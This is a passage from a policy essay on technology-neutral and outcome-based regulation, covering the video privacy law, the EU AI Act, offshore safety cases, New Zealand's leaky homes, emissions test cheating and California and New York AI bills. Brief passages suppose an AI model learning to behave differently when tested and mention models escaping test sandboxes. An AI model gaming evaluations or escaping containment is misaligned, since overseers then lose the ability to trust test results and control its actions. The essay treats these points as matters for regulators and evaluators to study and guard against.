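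The Supreme Court heard *Salazar v. Paramount Global* on 14 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Reporters disagreed about which way the Court was leaning. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as worried about departing from the law's original purpose and inviting a flood of lawsuits. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected the opposite.

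A lot of money depends on the answer, because the law sets damages of at least $2,500 per person. A video shop that disclosed the records of 2,000 customers would owe at least $5 million, while a website that did the same with a million subscribers would owe at least $2.5 billion. Congress wrote a definition that could cover new technology, but it chose the penalty with local video shops in mind.

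### The argument over neutrality

Reed (2007) observes in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that scholars who disagree about technology neutrality are often discussing different things. The term can mean that a law should treat online and offline conduct alike, that it should not favour one competing product over another, or that its wording should last. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, thinks the idea is most useful to people drafting legislation, who have to balance durability against legal certainty. In Koops's view, they should use more general wording only as far as people can still tell what the law requires. How far that is depends on the law's goal, how quickly the technology is changing, and how urgently people need certainty. Koops recommends combining general rules with concrete ones and reviewing them periodically.

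Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that technological change creates for law. New conduct may need a law of its own, as location tracking did. It may be unclear how an existing law applies, as with search queries. An existing law may cover too much or too little, as with the 180-day line. Or a law may become obsolete because the conduct it governs has disappeared or changed. Neutral wording is a good remedy for obsolescence, and it kept the video law applicable after cassettes fell out of use. But it can't determine what the policy should be for conduct that nobody has considered, and it can increase uncertainty, as it did in the website lawsuits.

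Ohm argued in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that Congress should name specific technologies when it gives the government surveillance powers. When the technology changes, a specific law stops working, and officials have to go back to Congress and explain what they want. Under a neutral law, they may gain a new power without a vote. For example, the 1986 text covered devices that recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line. Congress amended it in 2001 to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", so it can apply to communications services that legislators had not seen in 2001.

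The 180-day line fits poorly with Ohm's argument. It is a very specific rule, yet Congress has not successfully reviewed it in forty years. As the rule aged, it gave investigators more access, so they had no need to ask for a change. A specific law forces a review only if its ageing hurts someone with enough influence to get it changed. An AI threshold that covers too little hurts no such group, since the companies that escape it are content. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would be a more dependable way to force the review Ohm wanted.

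Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) criticised the approach in copyright. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so its rights extend automatically to technologies whose benefits and drawbacks Congress never weighed. The difficulty arose in a 2014 Supreme Court case about Aereo, a company that let customers watch broadcast television online. Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna and a separate copy of the programme so that it could argue that no single transmission went to "the public". The Act's neutral wording did not settle the case, and the Court ruled against Aereo six to three, largely because its service resembled those of the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover in 1976.

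Courts can make such comparisons even with old and narrow words. Leenes, a Dutch legal scholar, describes how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands treated electricity as property that a person could steal. Because people can control, transfer and accumulate electricity, and it has value, the judges found that it deserved the same protection as other assets. German judges of the same period refused to stretch their theft law to cover electricity, so the legislature had to pass a new law. How long a law's wording remains usable therefore depends partly on how judges interpret it.

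### The AI Act's "AI system"

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of techniques in an annex: machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches. The Commission could have updated the list by delegated act. The final text has no list. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

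The definition is durable. If a new technique replaced neural networks, the definition would probably cover it without an amendment. It provides less legal certainty, because most of its elements exclude very little. It covers systems that "may" adapt, so a system that never adapts can also qualify, and much ordinary software produces decisions with some autonomy. Whether a system is covered therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". Under a recital, the definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

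Suppose three welfare offices use software to decide which claims to investigate for fraud. One uses a neural network, another uses a simple statistical formula fitted to past cases, and the third uses a checklist written by a civil servant. The neural network is clearly an AI system and the checklist clearly isn't, but the formula is hard to classify. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission excluded some systems based on linear or logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, from the EU's definition of an AI system, while accepting that they can infer. Claimants could suffer the same harm in all three cases. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people by dividing their yearly income evenly across the year, a calculation so simple that the EU's definition probably wouldn't cover it.

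The guidelines give companies the kind of help that *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) recommends for small firms, which may otherwise have to guess what a general rule requires. Some neutral regulations include examples of compliant technologies for this reason. But the Commission's examples do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which can settle what "infers" means only after someone brings a case.

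Under the draft, officials would have decided whether a technique counted as AI before enforcing the law against it, and the Parliament and the Council could have objected. Under the final wording, a national regulator or judge will decide about one product at a time, usually after the company has put it on the market, and different countries may reach different answers in the meantime. In Kaplow's terms, much of a rule has become a standard. Courts have the advantage of seeing how a technology works and whom it has harmed. But they don't choose their cases or when those cases arrive, and their interpretations normally apply to past conduct too, so a company that read the definition reasonably in 2026 could learn years later that it had been breaking the law.

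The Act's broad definition of AI is less burdensome than it might be, because the heaviest duties apply only when a system also meets further triggers, such as being used to screen job applicants. Those further triggers were the first part of the Act to go out of date, when general-purpose models arrived. A neutral definition of AI could not have prevented that, since those models fitted even the 2021 list of techniques. The American video law has no further triggers to limit the effect of a broad reading, so once a website, a viewer and a disclosure fit its definitions, the website owes at least $2,500 for every viewer.

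## Rules that state a result: offshore safety, building codes and duties of care for AI

Neutral wording can keep a law applicable to new technology, but somebody still has to decide what companies must do. An outcome-based standard states only the required result, so a new method shouldn't make it obsolete. Britain has regulated offshore oil platforms largely in this way since the early 1990s, and most specialists think it has worked. New Zealand took the same approach to buildings in 1991, but tens of thousands of homes later leaked and rotted.

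### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. At the time British inspectors enforced one set of rigid rules on all installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). They had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called those visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The inspectors had missed obvious faults, and the inspectorate had long been short of staff. A stronger inspectorate might have done better with the same rules, so the disaster is not clear evidence against detailed rules.

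*The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) gives other reasons for preferring goals. It recalls the Hartley Colliery accident of 1862, when a broken beam blocked the mine's only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. That rule worked well for a simple danger, but major industrial accidents often happen because several faults coincide, and the next accident will probably involve a different combination. Cullen also thought that detailed rules tend to become obsolete and can weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. He still wanted some detailed rules, and Britain kept a strict requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines.

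*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) reports that the government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Energy Voice notes that some people had seen a conflict of interest in the old arrangement because the energy department also oversaw oil production.

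### How a safety case works

Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each installation must write a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, assesses the risks, and describes the equipment and management that will control them. The operator must also show that it has reduced the risks to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". HSE's specialists challenge the safety case and decide whether to accept it. Since the end of November 1995, operators have needed an accepted safety case to run any installation in British waters.

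The operator must then do what its safety case describes or face prosecution. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The law sets a general goal, and the company turns it into specific rules for its own platform, which inspectors can check.

The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, goes back to a 1949 case about a coal mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: £1 million is obviously disproportionate for saving five workers from bruised knees, but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

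Harder cases call for a calculation. In simplified notation, a precaution costs *C* and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by *p* for *T* years. The accident would kill *N* people, and officials value preventing one death at *V*. The operator may refuse the precaution only if

*C* > *D* × *p* × *T* × *N* × *V*

where *D* is a factor greater than 1 that tilts the decision towards safety. Suppose a £1 million fire wall lowers the chance of an explosion that would kill 150 people by 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years. It would save 0.3 lives on average, which is worth £600,000 if *V* is £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall. If *D* is 3, the operator has to build it, because the limit is then £1.8 million. HSE sets no fixed value for *D*, but it allows a larger disproportion when the initial risk is larger.

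Officials rarely need this arithmetic. They usually compare the operator's precautions with good practice, meaning the measures HSE has recognised as sufficient after discussions with employers, unions and specialists. As good practice improves, the duty becomes more demanding without a new law. It can also become less demanding if evidence shows a hazard is less serious than people thought. But an operator doesn't have to buy every new safety device, and HSE accepts that modernising old equipment may cost too much for the risk it removes.

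A dispute in the United States shows what this duty adds to specific rules. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the federal workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in further fines, partly because the refinery's relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP answered that the standard was only a "recommended practice", so no rule required it to upgrade existing valves. Hopkins (2012, *Explaining "Safety Case"*) argues that this defence would not have helped under the British test, because a court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

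### Did offshore safety improve?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared risks before and after planned improvements on 13 installations. The expected number of deaths fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. But the operators had calculated the risks themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Nine of 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Complying had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

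Major offshore disasters are too rare for a count of them to show whether the reforms worked. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, notes that British and Norwegian waters had two accidents with more than 100 deaths in the 1980s and none in the following 25 years. If such disasters had always happened at an average rate of one every 25 years, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that period even if the reforms had done nothing. Injury rates are no better as a guide, because they mostly reflect everyday hazards. Companies with very low injury rates have gone on to have major accidents.

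Leaks of oil and gas are more informative, since they can lead directly to a fire or an explosion. Hopkins found that major and significant leaks had fallen by at least half since 1992. The industry body OEUK provisionally counted no major leaks in 2024 or 2025 (*Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025*, 2026). Progress has been uneven, though. HSE, the regulator, warned the industry about stagnating safety performance in 2018 (*Process safety leadership of offshore operators*, 2025) and counted 91 leaks in 2021 (HSE, 2022).

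Comparisons with the United States also favour the British approach. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, said the death rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*. But the number of inspectors may have mattered more than the form of the rules. Britain had one inspector for every three installations and the United States had one for every 56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010).

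Hopkins thinks a safety case regime will almost certainly fail without a competent and independent regulator. His example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The air force had internally approved the aircraft's safety case, which missed the hazards that caused the crash. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson, a former offshore regulator, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why regulators have to challenge the argument. He agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

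### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed building standards with performance goals. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. Under the new code, which came into force on 1 January 1993, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage or undue dampness, but builders could choose how to achieve this.

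Many chose a smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, on houses with little or no roof overhang. Water got in through cracks and badly sealed windows and could not drain or dry out. During the 1990s builders had also begun using untreated timber, which rots much faster. The damage stayed hidden behind the cladding for years while builders built thousands more houses the same way.

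In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports the firm's cost estimate as NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 a home. A higher estimate, based on 110,000 homes, was NZ$33 billion, or 18% of the country's annual output.

In a 2003 study of the crisis, the political scientist Peter May blamed gaps in accountability more than the idea of performance goals. Builders had gained freedom, but nobody was firmly accountable for whether the finished house kept water out. Local councils approved building plans, and the 1991 Act let private certifiers compete with them for the work. Council officers and certifiers had to judge whether unfamiliar cladding would last, often with little evidence beyond the manufacturer's assurances. *Weathertight buildings and performance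 based regulation* adds that local authorities passed back little information about how the new rules were working.

Lawsuits and insurance didn't make up for weak checks. Many builders had set up a company for one project and closed it afterwards. Insurers stopped covering leaks, which drove private certifiers out of business. Owners could not sue over work more than ten years old. Councils often paid because they were the only defendants left with money. Under a rescue scheme introduced in 2011, the government and the council could each pay a quarter of an owner's repair bill, leaving the owner to pay the other half.

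New Zealand's Parliament replaced the law with the Building Act 2004, which kept the goals and mostly changed who could do the work and who checked it. The Act introduced licences for builders, required councils to meet accreditation standards before they could approve plans, and gave central government a stronger role. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new system as more conservative but still based on performance.

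### Why the results differed

The North Sea had a few large operators and a specialist regulator that could reject their safety arguments before work started. In 2021 HSE assessed 57 safety cases, inspected 112 installations and raised 752 cases of non-compliance. New Zealand's councils had to deal with thousands of houses a year, and no expert body examined each new design before builders copied it.

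Offshore operators also found out about problems sooner than builders did. A gas leak sets off an alarm and the operator reports it, so engineers can correct the fault before it kills anyone. Rot in a timber frame goes unnoticed until the damage is expensive. Finally, oil companies could afford the precautions and the compensation, whereas many of New Zealand's builders were no longer in business by the time owners discovered the rot.

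An outcome-based standard is therefore more likely to work if harm, or a reliable sign of it, appears early enough to correct. The regulator must also be able to judge a company's argument, and somebody must have the money to pay when the argument is wrong. Two cases can't prove that these conditions are enough, but New Zealand's experience suggests that stating a good goal does not make up for lacking them.

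### Tests that companies learn to pass

Regulators can avoid judging arguments if they can measure the result directly, but companies may then focus on doing well on the measurement. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines this problem in rules on diesel engines. In practice, an emissions limit requires low emissions only during the official test, and emissions on the road may be quite different.

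In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect a laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

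American officials had dealt with a similar trick in 1998, when the makers of heavy truck engines agreed to a settlement over software that saved fuel on long motorway drives by letting emissions rise. The official test at that time consisted mostly of city driving. Regulators can make such cheating harder by varying the test and checking products in normal use. An AI model may need even more of this checking, because it can learn to behave differently during a test without any engineer programming it to.

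### Duties of care in California and New York

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made an outcome-based duty central to California's AI law. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model's own criminal conduct, or other equally grave harm. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable.

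The bill used part of the safety case approach. It required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. But no official had to accept the protocol before the developer trained or released the model.

A duty of reasonable care stays current because courts can expect better precautions as knowledge improves. Courts often look to industry practice, as HSE does, but relying on it is difficult when only a few companies build the most advanced models and their methods change every few months. A developer could follow its rivals' best practice and a jury could still find it careless years later.

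If courts act only after a disaster, the developer may also be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million, or 2% of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, although insurers also have limited funds and little data for setting premiums. Examining the company's precautions before release doesn't depend on its ability to pay.

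The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, went further than a duty to take care. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version, negotiated with Governor Hochul, drops the ban and relies mainly on disclosure. AEI defends disclosure as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

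Disclosure laws also don't prescribe a method, but they require less than an outcome-based standard does. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, which resembles the British rule that an operator must follow its own safety case. But the British operator must also satisfy HSE that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, while SB 53 lets developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

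### Safety cases for AI

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases too. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The simplest is that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer could argue that the developer's controls would stop it, or that the model would behave well even without them. For very advanced models, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems it has shown to be trustworthy.

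As models improve, developers can no longer use the simplest safety argument and have to rely on ones that are harder to prove. A legal requirement to make a safety case can stay the same, since the law does not have to specify which argument to use, but reviewing the case gets harder as the danger grows.

Engineers assessing an oil platform can draw on decades of data about leaks, fires and broken equipment. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the probability *p* in the ALARP calculation would be largely a guess. The ALARP test could still help with cheap precautions. A company whose model escaped from a test environment would struggle to show that better isolation was grossly disproportionate to the risk, unless the evaluation needed internet access.

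Independent review is also still rare. Google DeepMind reviews its safety cases itself before release, which leaves it open to the weakness that Hopkins saw in the Nimrod case. METR, an outside body, came closer to HSE's role when it examined the argument in Anthropic's risk report and found it inadequate, as described earlier, but it could not stop the company from going ahead.

### Regulatory markets and SB 813

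Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed getting more expert reviewers through regulatory markets, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. Officials would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

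Private regulators could pay enough to attract AI specialists, and could change their methods without waiting for legislation. They would also have an incentive to be lenient, because developers would choose which regulator to hire. New Zealand's private certifiers had the same incentive. Hadfield's plan therefore depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the required outcome, which is hard when that outcome is the absence of a rare disaster.

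California enacted a first, partial version, SB 813, in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it the first law of its kind in the country and a "voluntary flexible framework". By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. It must also regularly review the criteria and revise them as technology changes.

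The act leaves out two essential parts of Hadfield's plan. It sets no level of safety for verifiers to enforce and doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards. Another might have protected developers of certified models from some lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Under the final act, a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof that the developer was careful. This avoids shielding companies from liability just because they passed a weak audit, but it also gives them less reason to pay for a thorough one.

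Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but they can still find it hard to stay independent. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could afford many investigations on that scale without help from the companies or the state.

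The Governor of California names Hadfield among the experts who advised on the state's November 2026 report. If the legislature adopts the report's baseline standards and required independent testing, SB 813's voluntary verifiers could come much closer to her proposal.

### Learning without a catastrophe

Outcome-based rules normally improve as regulators see which methods fail. A common objection is that regulators cannot rely on this process for AI catastrophes, since the first failure could kill thousands of people or more. This is true of any system that acts only after the final harm, and it is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

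Offshore regulators faced a smaller version of this problem and dealt with it by examining safety cases in advance and tracking leaks. AI regulators could similarly track sandbox escapes, thefts of model weights and safeguard failures. California's November report recommends wider incident reporting, which would help.

These warning signs are less reliable for AI. Engineers know how a gas leak becomes an explosion, but nobody knows how many sandbox escapes to expect before a catastrophe, or whether there would be any. A model might help one user make a biological weapon without any earlier incident for regulators to investigate. Regulators could also track the wrong thing and be falsely reassured, as oil companies were by low injury rates. Where no dependable warning exists, the developer's argument has to be convincing before release, and the regulator has to be willing to reject it if it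 isn't.

### Who owes the duty

Even a well-written duty needs a trigger that determines who it applies to. SB 1047's duty of care covered only models above its compute and cost thresholds, so it would have gone out of date along with them. Britain's trigger for offshore safety cases is easier to apply because oil platforms are large and officials can find and count them. Some companies still thought it was too broad. In HSE's 1995 survey, drilling firms complained that the rules were a response to a fire on a production platform and had little relevance to their rigs.

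Britain also has a general duty, which makes that trigger less important. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, every employer must protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. A small shop can usually comply cheaply because its risks are low. Only operators of especially hazardous sites have to submit a safety case.

An AI law could follow the same pattern. Anyone who developed or substantially modified a model would owe a duty of reasonable care, and only those whose models exceeded a compute or capability threshold would also have to submit a safety case for review. If better algorithms let a dangerous model fall below the threshold, its developer would still owe the duty of care even without having to submit a safety case. Small firms would have to work out what reasonable care meant for them, and without something like HSE's published good practice, many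 would need to pay a lawyer.
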